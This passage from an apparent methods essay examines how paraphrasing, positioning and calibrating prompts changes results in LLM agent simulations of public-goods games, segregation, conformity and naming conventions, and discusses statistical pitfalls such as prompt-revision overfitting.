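In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". As *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) explains, researchers commit it when they draw broad conclusions from particular words or sentences without allowing for the possibility that others might have given a different result. Running one prompt a thousand times gives a precise result for that prompt, but doesn't show what result a paraphrase would give.

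RePair therefore varies several texts at once. A *configuration* consists of a language model and one wording each of the rule, the agents' profiles and the description of their world. Liu and colleagues run each configuration first without the rule, as a baseline, and then with the rule added as a single sentence to every agent's profile. All paraphrases of a rule must keep the same attitude, holder of that attitude and object.

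For rule *r* in configuration *i*, the effect is

$$\delta_i(r)=\sigma_r\,[\,Y_i(r)-Y_i(0)\,]$$

Here $Y_i(r)$ is the group's outcome with the rule and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome without it. The researchers register a prediction in advance, and σ is +1 if they expect the outcome to rise and −1 if they expect it to fall, so a positive δ always means that the prediction was right. The rule's overall effect is the average of δ over all configurations. Dividing that average by the standard deviation of δ gives the rule's *control power*:

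$$CP_r=\frac{\text{mean of }\delta_i(r)}{\text{standard deviation of }\delta_i(r)}$$

Suppose two rules each raise cooperation by 12 points on average. If the effect's standard deviation is 10 points for one rule and 40 for the other, their control powers are 1.2 and 0.3, respectively.

### Five rules in a public-goods game

The main test adapts a game that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran with human volunteers. Four players each receive 20 credits in each of ten periods and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every credit in the project pays 0.4 credits to each player, so a player who contributes $g_i$ earns

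$$20-g_i+0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4}g_j$$

Each player earns 32 credits if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything earns 44. In a second stage, players see one another's contributions and can pay to reduce someone else's earnings.

The human players punished free riders more heavily the further the free riders' contributions fell below those of the other players. In groups that stayed together and could punish, 82.5% of players contributed all their credits in the final period. When players could not punish, between 53% and 75% contributed nothing by the end.

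Liu and colleagues used 268 configurations, 67 for each of four models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-4.7 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 4). They ran each configuration once as a baseline and once under each of five rules, for a total of 1,608 runs. The registered outcome was contribution frequency, the share of decisions in which a player contributed any amount. It was 84.8% in the baseline.

| Original wording of the added sentence | Prediction | Contribution frequency | Control power | Average contribution |
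|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You take the option that leaves you the most credits." | Fall | −78.6 points | 2.90 | −7.61 credits |
| "You put in about what you expect the others to put in." | Rise | +12.0 points | 0.59 | +0.98 credits |
| "You will not meet these people again." | Fall | −11.5 points | 0.38 | −0.93 credits |
| "You do not like ending a period with less than the others got." | Rise | +0.4 points | 0.01 | +1.26 credits |
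| "You are willing to spend to make a point, even when it costs you." | Rise | −2.7 points | −0.11 | +1.45 credits |

The second and third rules have effects of almost the same size, but the third has less control power because its effect varied more between configurations. The comparison also favours rules that lower cooperation, because the frequency of cooperation can rise by only 15.2 points from its baseline of 84.8%. The conditional-cooperation sentence in the second row produced about four-fifths of that possible rise.

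Which rule promotes cooperation most also depends on how cooperation is measured. Liu and colleagues measured how often players contributed, so a player who contributes one credit counts the same as one who contributes 20. The three rules that were supposed to increase cooperation rank in the opposite order when compared by average contribution. They chose frequency before they saw the results, so they did not pick it to get a particular ranking.

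The last sentence in the table more than tripled punishment, from 6.7 acts per run to 22.3, but did not make contributions more frequent. The baseline runs suggest that more punishment of this kind gives free riders little reason to change. In those runs, 52% of punishment fell on players who had contributed at least their group's average, and players who had just been punished contributed no more often in the next period than the others did.

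### What separates robust rules from fragile ones

All 26 wordings of the money rule lowered contribution frequency, and even the weakest lowered it by more than two standard deviations of the baseline. The effect probably persists across wordings because it is obvious how to follow the rule in this game. Each contributed credit returns only 0.4 credits to the contributor, so a player who wants the most credits should keep them all, if punishment is ignored.

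Liu and colleagues had already seen signs of this result while preparing the experiment. When they first told the players to maximise their final earnings, contributions fell to near zero. They replaced that instruction with a neutral one, but the money rule put much the same instruction back. They describe this rule as a check, and it does confirm that the method can detect a very large effect. But it is not a hard test of paraphrasing, because the rule nearly tells players how much to contribute.

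The sentence about disliking inequality describes a feeling but doesn't specify a response. Suppose three players contribute 10 credits each and the fourth contributes nothing. The contributors earn 22 credits each and the fourth earns 32. A contributor who dislikes having less can stop contributing, or can punish the fourth player to encourage a contribution next time. The sentence raised punishment by 4.6 acts per run, but contribution frequency hardly changed on average.

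Half of this rule's wordings moved the outcome in the opposite direction to the prediction. That sounds like proof that a paraphrase can reverse a rule, but a rule with no effect in any wording would produce the same split by chance. Each wording appeared in only 5 to 22 configurations, or about ten on average. The rule's published standard error implies that its effect varied by about 28 points between configurations, so the standard error for a single wording is roughly

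$$\frac{28}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 9\text{ points}$$

Because the average effect is near zero and the estimates are so uncertain, about half of them would be negative even if all 26 wordings worked identically. The estimates range from −1.18 to +0.76 baseline standard deviations, but the extremes of 26 noisy estimates usually lie far apart. Liu and colleagues ran each rule once per configuration, so the effect of a wording is hard to separate from ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the most extreme wordings in new configurations would show which of them really reverse the rule. Noise can't explain the effect of the money rule, which is 79 points with an error of 9.

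The other rules offer a clue about what makes a sentence fragile. To decide whether 26 wordings were enough, the researchers calculated

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the wordings' effects}}{\sqrt{\text{number of wordings}}}$$

and aimed for a tenth of the baseline's standard deviation. The sentences about matching others' contributions and spending to make a point reached this target with fewer than half of their wordings. The sentences about disliking inequality and never meeting again needed nearly all of theirs. The first two describe something a player does, while the other two give a feeling and a fact, from which the model must work out what to do. However, the effects of the second pair also varied more between configurations in general, so noise may explain part of the difference.

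Two other studies fit this explanation. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that much of the sensitivity in text classification came from prompts that left out clear instructions or the list of permitted labels. In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) found that giving agents a role did not reliably control them. For example, agents playing economists should have been less swayed by how a choice was presented than agents playing ordinary people, but the models did not consistently show this difference.

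Rewording the background can also matter. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 classic social experiments, each with and without one change in conditions, and checked whether the change had an effect in the same direction as in the human study. The score is the share of effects in the right direction minus the share in the wrong one. GLM-5.3 scored 0.453. Under five paraphrases of the role instruction that all agents shared, its score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593, whereas doubling the number of agents made no significant difference. That range compares the best and worst of five paraphrases, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical one. The scores varied even though both conditions in each experiment used the same role instruction. A paired comparison therefore doesn't remove the influence of background wording if that wording changes how agents respond to the change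 in conditions. This is a good reason for RePair to vary the profile and the world description along with the rule.

### Moving the same sentence

Liu and colleagues also tested position in 28 configurations by moving each rule, without changing its wording, from the end of the profile to just after its opening. The money rule's effect changed by only 0.2 points, but the effect of the conditional cooperation rule fell by 7.9 points from 12.0. The inequality rule's effect fell by 10.9 points, from near zero to a drop in contributions of about 10 points.

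These shifts are less certain than the main effects. If the difference between two positions varies across configurations as much as the difference between rule and baseline, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points for conditional cooperation and 11 for inequality. Both shifts would then be barely distinguishable from chance.

It is also too early to conclude that important instructions belong at the end, because a good position in one prompt may be a poor one in another. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models pairs of conflicting instructions, such as two ways of naming the fields in a file. When both were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the instructions came in separate messages, the later one was followed more often in 16 of the 26 combinations of model and thinking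 mode. These results don't contradict the conditional-cooperation result, since no other instruction in that prompt directly conflicted with the conditional-cooperation sentence and the models tested were different.

### How many configurations are enough?

Liu and colleagues tested how many configurations their conclusions required by repeatedly drawing random samples from the 268 configurations and comparing each sample's conclusions with those of the full set. The money rule was the strongest in 99.91% of samples of four configurations and in every sample of eight.

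Reaching the right conclusion about all five rules took far more. The conclusion for each rule is whether its 90% interval lies entirely on the predicted side of zero.

| Configurations in the sample | Samples that matched the full set on all five rules |
|---|---|
| 20 | 51.9% |
| 40 | 80.4% |
| 61 | 90.3% |
| 268 | 94.2% |

Control power explains most of this pattern. The interval excludes zero when the average effect is more than about 1.65 standard errors, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of configurations *n*. A rule therefore has roughly an even chance of passing when

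$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.65}{CP}\right)^2$$

That gives 8 configurations for conditional cooperation, 19 for the sentence about never meeting again, and more than 10,000 for the inequality rule. The inequality rule's occasional success in a sample is therefore mostly luck, and this rule accounts for most of the disagreement that remains at 268.

Agreement with the full set doesn't guarantee a correct result, and adding configurations can't compensate for models missing from the set. The money rule was strongest in all four models, but conclusions about each of the other rules varied by model, so an average over these four might not predict the result in a fifth.

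### "Pick one action"

Before testing any rule, Liu and colleagues decided practical details such as how many actions an agent may take at each step. A second simulation, of residential segregation, shows how much such a detail can matter. It models a block of 32 homes in mid-century America, where 30% of households are Black at the start. In each of twenty half-year periods, households learn about their neighbours and recent departures, then choose from eleven actions, including talking to neighbours, looking into other housing and moving away.

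When told to "pick one action", households decided to move in all six baseline runs. When told to "pick as many or as few as the situation calls for", they did so in only one of six, and filled their turns with conversation and routine activities instead. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Moving was an available action in both versions, and neither phrase mentions it. Because almost nobody moved under the open-ended version, a researcher using it could easily have concluded that households' preferences about their neighbours had no effect.

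The edit changes the permitted actions, so it is not a paraphrase. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues more generally that the available actions can affect a simulation's outcome independently of the model's abilities.

Liu and colleagues have a calibration rule meant to keep choices like "pick one action", which produces more moving, from rigging the result. Calibration often means adjusting a simulation until its output matches real data, but in RePair a setting qualifies if the program runs correctly, the behaviour that the rules concern actually occurs, and the outcome has room both to rise and to fall. For the housing block, this meant an average of about seven departures per run. The researchers did not require any particular difference between white and Black departure rates, which was the outcome of interest. If several settings qualify, they keep the simplest.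 They fix every setting before running any candidate rules, whereas the ants' prompt went through repeated revisions until the colony foraged as expected.

They followed this principle in a third simulation, of group discussion. Human groups often become more extreme when they discuss a question, but in the calibration runs the agents' opinions drifted towards the middle. The researchers kept the set-up anyway, because opinions could still move in either direction.

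Calibration still limits which models are included. Only four of twelve models passed the screening for the housing block, and four of seven passed for the public-goods game. The results therefore describe models whose agents move or contribute enough to begin with, not language models in general.

In the calibrated block, a sentence saying that the family would rather not live where most neighbours belong to another group raised the white departure rate from 5.8% to 11.2% per period, and the Black rate from 3.4% to 5.2%. The block starts out 70% white, so the sentence, taken literally, at first gives only Black households a reason to leave. Training data about white flight in that era may have influenced the models' responses, along with the stated condition. Departures in the first few periods would be the best test of this, because the block's make-up changes as households leave.

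### An effect that came too early

Liu and colleagues tested 23 rules across four simulations. For 12 of them, the interval for the effect was entirely on the predicted side of zero, compared with about one expected by chance. But their fourth simulation showed that a rule can change the outcome for a different reason from the one its theory proposes.

The simulation is based on a claim by James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis that cooperation spreads from person to person, even between people who never meet. Sixteen agents play the public-goods game without punishment at four tables for five periods. They change tables after each period, and no two agents meet twice. Between periods, a screen shows each agent what the players at its last table contributed. If cooperation is contagious, agents who see generous contributions should become more generous themselves and influence the players at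 their next tables.

Three of the five rules changed contributions significantly. But most of the effect was already present in the first period, before any agent had seen what the others contributed.

| What the added sentence describes | Change in first period | Average change over five periods |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what the people around you were doing | +1.6 credits | +1.76 credits |
| Treating what people put in as normal behaviour | +0.7 credits | +0.92 credits |
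| Believing that one person easing off makes little difference | −1.2 credits | −1.80 credits |

In the first row, contributions in the later periods must have averaged about 1.8 credits above the baseline, hardly more than in the first period. The agents seem to have become more generous when they read the sentence, before they had anyone to imitate. Someone looking only at the five-period average could have mistaken this for cooperation spreading through the group.

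The evidence from people is disputed. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* found no positive contagion among players who kept the same neighbours throughout, although Fowler and Christakis analysed changing groups.

Contagion could still have added to the effect in later periods. Researchers could test this by running the same rules with the screen switched off. Any part of the effect that remained could not have come from seeing what others contributed.

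## Populations that follow the majority: why the same rewording can matter greatly or hardly at all

In Liu and colleagues' test of contagious cooperation, most of each rule's effect appeared before the agents had seen what anyone else did. By contrast, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied a simulation in which agents do little besides react to one another. They measured how strongly a model follows the majority, and their results help explain why a slight rewording can transform one group but leave another unchanged.

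### Fifty agents and two opinions

Each of 50 agents supports one of two opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs". At every step the program picks an agent at random and sends the model the other 49 agents' opinions, listed under random names and in random order. The model answers with the opinion the agent will support. The prompt contains no arguments, no reward for agreeing and no record of the agent's own earlier opinion.

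The balance of opinion, *m*, is the number of agents supporting the first opinion minus the number supporting the second, divided by the total. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. De Marzo and colleagues measured how likely an agent was to choose the first opinion at each value of *m*, for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Nearly all the results fit one S-shaped curve:

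$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\}$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. β is the strength of conformity. The bias *h* is positive if the model favours the first opinion and negative if it favours the second. With no bias (*h* = 0), an agent facing a 60–40 majority joins it 69% of the time if β is 2, but only 55% if β is 0.5.

Some groups had two stable outcomes. When agents running on Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards the first. When 90% of them started with the second, nearly every run stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups running on the same model ended up supporting renewables from every starting point. The researchers estimate that over 60% of the pairs of positions allow two stable outcomes with Gemma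 3 27B, and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

### The threshold at b = 1

A simplified version without bias shows where the second outcome comes from. If agents choose the first opinion with probability *P*, the balance they produce is on average *P* − (1 − *P*), which equals tanh(*bm*), with *b* in place of β. The group stops changing when its choices reproduce the balance it already has:

$$m=\tanh(b\,m)$$

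An even split always satisfies this equation, but it isn't always stable. Suppose chance gives one side a lead of 0.10 and all the agents then answer again. If *b* is 0.9, the lead shrinks to about 0.09, then 0.08, and eventually disappears. If *b* is 1.1, the lead grows to 0.11, then 0.12, until the curve flattens and the group settles near *m* = 0.5 or −0.5, a split of 75 to 25.

| Change in *b* | Balance before | Balance after | Larger side, before and after |
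|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 50% and 50% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0 | +0.50 or −0.50 | 50% and 75% |
| 1.9 to 2.1 | +0.95 or −0.95 | +0.97 or −0.97 | 97% and 98% |

A rewording that raises *b* by 0.2 therefore has a large effect when *b* is near 1 and hardly any elsewhere. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) places the threshold at the same point in a related model of debating agents. The particles in Vicsek's model also lost alignment at a critical level of noise. Pheromone lets an early lead grow in a similar way.

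The sharp threshold applies only to very large groups. With 50 agents and *b* at 1.1, a lead of 0.5 is less than twice as likely at any moment as an exact tie, so the group keeps drifting from one side to the other. In a group this size, the rewording would have a gradual effect.

### A slight bias picks the side

With no bias, chance decides which side wins. Suppose that the strength of majority-following, *b*, is 1.1 and the bias, *h*, is 0.01. A large group that starts evenly split then settles with 77% of agents on the favoured side (*m* = 0.54). The other side can still win, but only if it starts with more than about 56% of the agents. If *h* is 0.02, the favoured side always ends up with 79%. Yet a single agent facing an evenly split group would choose that side only 51% of the time, which is easy to mistake for no preference.

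Interaction also enlarges a small bias below the threshold. A single agent facing an even split leans by about *bh*, while the whole group settles at about

$$m\approx\frac{bh}{1-b}$$

The group's lean is therefore 1/(1 − *b*) times the single agent's, which makes it twice as large when *b* is 0.5 and ten times as large when *b* is 0.9. The interaction gap in the cooperation games is another measure of such a difference. If agents move away from what the others are doing, *b* is negative and interaction shrinks the effect, much as it did in the simulated epidemic when people went out more because others had stayed at home.

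De Marzo and colleagues also give the largest bias that still allows two stable outcomes:

$$h_c(\beta)=\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is 0.019 for β = 1.1, 0.14 for β = 1.5 and 0.27 for β = 2. Groups that conform strongly can therefore also be sensitive to wording if their bias is close to the limit.

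How much a rewording changes the outcome depends on where the group starts. For example, a rewording might raise *h* from 0.13 to 0.15 in a large group with β at 1.5. From an even split, about 96% of the agents end up on the favoured side under either wording. If all the agents start on the other side, 83% stay there under the original wording, but under the new wording the group switches and 96% end up on the favoured side. A researcher who started every run from an even split would conclude that the rewording had no effect.

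### Five ways to introduce a list

De Marzo and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini with five introductions to the list of opinions, using three pairs of opinions. The list and the closing instruction stayed the same across introductions. The original introduction explained that the list contained the other AI assistants' opinions. Three others described the agents as "fellow" assistants, survey respondents or participants in a discussion, and the fifth stated briefly that other assistants had taken positions.

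The curve kept its S shape in every case, so the tendency to follow the majority does not depend on one particular phrase. But the curve's steepness and bias shifted. The researchers conclude that, for some pairs, one introduction may allow two stable outcomes where another allows only one.

This conclusion comes from the fitted curves, since the researchers did not simulate whole groups with the other four introductions. It is still a reasonable inference, because the formula for the limit worked in simulations with the original prompt. When groups started at a balance of 0.9 against the model's bias, the formula correctly separated those that stayed there from those that returned.

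Not all five introductions are paraphrases. The discussion version leaves out that the other participants are AI systems, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models' conformity depends on who their peers are supposed to be. The shortest version is the closest to a true rewording of the original. (The paper itself prints the original in two forms, one with "AI agents" and one with "AI assistants".)

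It isn't clear whether newer models will conform more or less. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow the majority more strongly than smaller ones from the same family. By contrast, Hashemi and colleagues, whose agents recommended songs to one another, found that group choices stayed closer to independent judgment when the model scored higher on general benchmarks, and also when it was a reasoning model. The tasks may explain the difference. The song agents could read the lyrics and judge for themselves, while De Marzo's agents had only two labels and a list, and answered with little or no reasoning. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own*, earlier studies found that conformity rises with difficulty and uncertainty.

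### A bias that appears only after agents meet

Testing agents individually can miss the bias that decides a group's choice. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents settle on a name. The program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose Q or M. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five rounds but did not mention a wider group.

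| Model | Single agents with no history that chose M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the percentages for single agents differs significantly from 50%, but the groups running on Llama models strongly preferred M. Claude's 26 out of 40 could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

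The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 through the first three rounds. After one round, an agent almost always kept a name that had matched and switched if it hadn't, whichever letter was involved. The bias appeared after two failures in a row. An agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, but one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. This raised the overall share choosing M to 56% by the third round. Agents then met M more often, so they matched on it more often and kept it.

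So single agents did have a bias, but only in how they responded to certain histories, which a test with an empty memory could not detect. With two names and five remembered rounds, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible full memories, few enough to test them all. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's probabilities for every possible memory and simulated groups from the stored values. The results closely matched simulations that called the model directly.

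The stored values also allowed simulations of much larger groups. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the group grew. Random early leads are smaller in a large group, so a weak bias has more influence. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A rewording that shifts single choices by a percentage point might therefore have no noticeable effect in a group of ten agents but determine the outcome in a group of a thousand.

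Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested Llama 3 with a narrative prompt and a bullet-point prompt, using random strings as names. Groups still developed a preference for one string under both prompts. This supports the claim that collective bias does not depend on one prompt layout, but it is a weaker result than finding that the same string wins under every prompt.

### When the winner is a lottery

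Even when the options are neutral for the model, the group can settle on one, and which one varies from run to run. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes this for 24 GPT-4o agents choosing among three labels. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, found the same with Claude Haiku 4.5.

This makes it easy to credit a prompt with an effect it didn't have. Hashemi and colleagues ran eight separate groups of 720 agents for each model and condition, with the same songs and prompts. When the agents could see earlier recommendations, the groups ended up with different favourites. When songs were also sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did, in all 13 models. Comparing two wordings therefore requires many groups. Adding agents to a single group doesn't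 help, because they all follow the same early lead.

### Four variants that left the main finding intact

Other results hold up better. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, compared five models with people who had chosen between energy policies or messaging apps. The description of each option included the percentage of friends who already supported or used it. From the choices, the researchers estimated each agent's threshold, the share of friends who must adopt an option before the agent does:

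$$\tau=\frac{U_0-U_A}{\gamma}$$

Here $U_0$ is the value of adopting nothing, $U_A$ is the value of the option's own features, and γ is the weight the agent gives to its friends' choices. All five models had lower average thresholds than people. In simulations on real school friendship networks, replacing 20% of the people with GPT-3.5 agents more than doubled the number who switched to a new app.

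Feng and colleagues then tested four prompt variants on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. One gave each agent the same sets of options as the person it imitated, another also shuffled their order, a third removed the agent's memory of earlier answers, and a fourth shortened the background text by over 40%. Thresholds changed slightly but stayed below the human ones. Only the fourth variant is a rewording, and it also leaves out some details. The finding is also less sensitive to wording than an exact outcome would be, because a rewording would have to close the whole gap between models and people to overturn it.

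The researchers did not rerun the network simulations, but they expected the same pattern because the thresholds determine who adopts. That is plausible for averages over 18 networks and 36 options, but whether a single contagion spreads can depend on one person's threshold. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in which the first will riot alone, the second will join one rioter, the third will join two, and so on, until everyone is rioting. If the second person instead waits for two rioters, the riot stops at one person, although the average threshold has risen by only 0.01.

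### Mixing "collective" and "selfish" agents

A group can also cross a threshold when some of its members have a different prompt. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to design either a "collective" or a "selfish" strategy for a game and write it as program code. This is a content change, since the two words describe different behaviour. The code then played 20 rounds in groups of up to 256, so the wording influenced each agent only when the model designed its strategy.

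In a public-goods game where each agent contributes everything or nothing, group earnings with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini collapsed when the share of collective agents fell to around 40%. Willis and colleagues suggest that these agents cooperate as long as a large enough minority also cooperates.

A small change in the share of collective agents can end cooperation. Suppose collective agents contribute in the first round, and later only if at least 40% of the others contributed in the previous round, while selfish agents never contribute. With 41% collective agents, the group achieves 41% of the possible gain from cooperation, but with 39%, cooperation ends after one round and the group achieves about 2%. Real strategies have different thresholds, which makes the drop less sudden. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's groups kept earning well even when every agent was selfish, because its selfish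 strategies cooperated more readily.

Each prompt's share of the population may change if users copy whoever earns more. In simulations of such copying, groups of four achieved 57% to 91% of the possible gain, depending on the game, and groups of 64 achieved 4% to 23%.

The study also includes something closer to a paraphrase test, because the researchers used four words for each attitude. The words for one attitude were "collective", "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". In all three models, the strategies for "collective" in a game about harvesting a shared resource were closer to the selfish strategies than to those for the other three words. "Collective" may simply be a poor synonym, since it can describe how a group works as well as a concern for others. The main simulations used all four words equally, so they don't show what would happen if every agent had the same one. Near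 a threshold, replacing "collective" with "altruistic" might be enough to keep the resource from running out.

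## What repeated prompt revision establishes, and what it does not

A researcher who wants a trail to form, or a shared resource to last, can keep rewording the prompt until that happens. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues stopped after nine versions of the ant prompt and five of the bird prompt, when both groups behaved much like the NetLogo originals. The value of such a result depends on why the prompt was revised.

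### Four aims

Someone may revise a prompt to get answers that the simulator can read, to make the group imitate a reference model or produce a particular pattern, or to explain why the pattern arises.

| Aim | What a successful revision supports | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Readable answers | Nearly all of the claim | A count of unreadable answers in new runs |
| Imitation of a reference model | Agreement on whatever the researcher compared | Decisions compared one by one, including in situations that played no part in the revision |
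| A wanted pattern | The pattern can occur with this prompt and this model | New runs, scored by a measure chosen in advance |
| An explanation | Very little | Removal of single edits, rival prompts and a test of the supposed mechanism |

The bird prompt largely met the first aim in version 2, when GPT-4o began to return only JSON. Imitation is harder to confirm because results can match by accident. GPT-4o's sample bird reached the right heading through a wrong calculation, and the two ant colonies collected about the same amount of food although their search times differed.

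One clear run is enough to show that a pattern can occur. The claim that a prompt reliably produces trails is stronger, and the claim that ants form trails because they follow the prompt's rules is stronger still. The published ant results support the claim that organised foraging is possible with GPT-4o and roughly support the match in total food. They don't show which of the eight edits the colony needed.

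### The case for revision as debugging

A programmer who ports a simulation to a new programming language runs both versions and corrects the new one where they differ. Bugs in earlier versions don't count against the result. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues also had an original program to compare with, and they came to suspect the compass fault by checking GPT-4o's headings against it. This is a better method than rewording the prompt until the agents flock.

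The faults the researchers found in the prompts are also worth knowing about, and would be even if the final prompts had scored badly. An instruction that doesn't say where 0 degrees points is ambiguous to any reader, and an instruction that covers only ants with a scent to follow leaves out the other ants. The researchers found some of the ambiguities using feedback from the language model. Such feedback can suggest where to look, but a model's account of its own mistake is only a hypothesis until someone changes the prompt and tests it.

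This defence works as long as each decision has a right answer. Wilensky's program supplies one for every ant, but modellers most want language models for decisions where no program can supply one, such as how to react to news of an epidemic. A researcher who revises the prompt for such a decision until the town "looks realistic" is using the expected result as the reference model.

Debugging is still possible there if the researcher separates faults from unwelcome results. Liu and colleagues do this in RePair, their method for testing behavioural rules. Before any run, they use the description of the simulated world to write checks that the program must pass. If they later find a fault that no check covers, they add a check, repair the fault and rerun every baseline it affected. They never remove or loosen an existing check, and they don't count an outcome that contradicts the theory as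 a fault.

### Edits that nobody took out again

The ant researchers added their edits in sequence, so the effect of each edit could depend on what was already in the prompt. In a made-up example, a colony collects 10 units of food without a trail-following rule or an exploration rule, 10 with only the trail rule, 40 with only the exploration rule and 85 with both. The trail rule would add nothing if it were introduced first, but 45 units if it were introduced after the exploration rule.

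| Test | Gain credited to the trail rule | Gain credited to the exploration rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add the trail rule first | 0 | 75 |
| Add the exploration rule first | 45 | 30 |
| Remove each rule from the finished prompt | 45 | 75 |

In the order that the ant researchers used, the trail rule would have looked useless. The removal test shows that the finished prompt needs both rules. (The losses add up to 120 although the total gain is only 75, so they aren't shares of the credit.)

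Removing an edit can also show that it is no longer useful. Adding the word "only" in version 7 stopped ants from making needless trips home, but version 8 told ants with no food and no pheromone to leave the nest. The word "only" may now have no effect, or may even discourage ants from using nest scent to find their way out.

The obstacle is cost. Five runs of one prompt take 50,000 requests (10 ants × 1,000 steps × 5 runs), so removing each of the eight edits in turn takes 400,000. Testing every combination of edits, which would show how they interact, takes

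$$2^8\times 50{,}000 = 12.8\text{ million}$$

If requests are sent one at a time and each takes two seconds, one prompt takes about 28 hours, the eight removals about nine days, and all 256 combinations almost ten months.

In the ant simulation, GPT-4o can receive at most 144 different descriptions. A researcher could collect 20 answers to each, which takes 2,880 requests, and have the simulated ants draw from the stored answers. The simulation could then be run any number of times without further requests. Flint and colleagues used the same method for their naming game.

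Of the 256 combinations, 128 keep the direction words from version 5, so they have the same short list of descriptions. Together they would take 368,640 requests, fewer than simulating the eight removals directly. The other 128 give the model numerical scent readings, which vary too much to store, so they would still need 6.4 million requests.

### When the score picks the prompt

Suppose a researcher runs nine equally good prompts five times each and reports the best average score. The winning prompt will have won by chance. If the scores vary independently and follow a bell curve, its score will exceed the true average by about 1.5 standard errors, and by more if the researcher tests more prompts.

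| Equally good prompts compared | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 9 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If the runs of each prompt vary as little as those of version 9, with a standard deviation of 7 units, the standard error of the mean over five runs is 7/√5 ≈ 3.1 units. The best-scoring of nine prompts would then look about 4.6 units better than it is. If the runs varied as much as the rule-based colony's, with a standard deviation of 20 units, the overestimate would be 13 units.

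Jimenez-Romero and colleagues didn't choose version 9 in this way, since they never scored the other eight. Still, they revised the prompt until the ants foraged as they wanted, and then reported how well the ants foraged. A colony can look organised partly by luck, so they may have stopped revising after a lucky run. The average of the five scored runs is free of this bias if their seeds played no part in the revision, but some bias could remain if seeds were reused.

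Automatic prompt optimizers have a standard protection against this problem. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. A program runs a prompt on training examples and collects the wrong answers. A language model reads them and writes new variants of the prompt, and the program keeps whichever does best on a separate validation set. After at most three rounds, the winning prompt is scored on a test set that influenced neither its wording nor its selection. The ant researchers did the equivalent of the training step by hand, but had no separate validation set.

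Revising a prompt can improve accuracy less on new examples than on the examples used to guide the revision. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 prompts edited by an optimizer. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the examples that guided the optimizer and 5.2 points on new ones, so about a third of the gain was lost. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the guiding examples, three did not improve on the new ones. Copying benchmark text into the prompts doesn't seem to be the main reason, since 16 of the 19 final prompts (the 17 edited ones and two unedited ones) shared no run of eight words with the benchmark.

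Gains can also survive a stricter test. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 tasks to choose a prompt for an AI research assistant, then tested it on 500 tasks whose topics were not used in the optimization. The new prompt beat the original by 0.079 on a composite score, a difference far too consistent to be chance. But the same score had guided the search for the prompt, so testing on new topics can't show whether the prompt raised the score in ways that a human reader wouldn't value, just as testing with new seeds can't show whether total food is a good measure of antlike foraging.

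### A prompt for one model

The nine ant prompts also show what GPT-4o in particular misunderstood. Another model might need a different set of edits.

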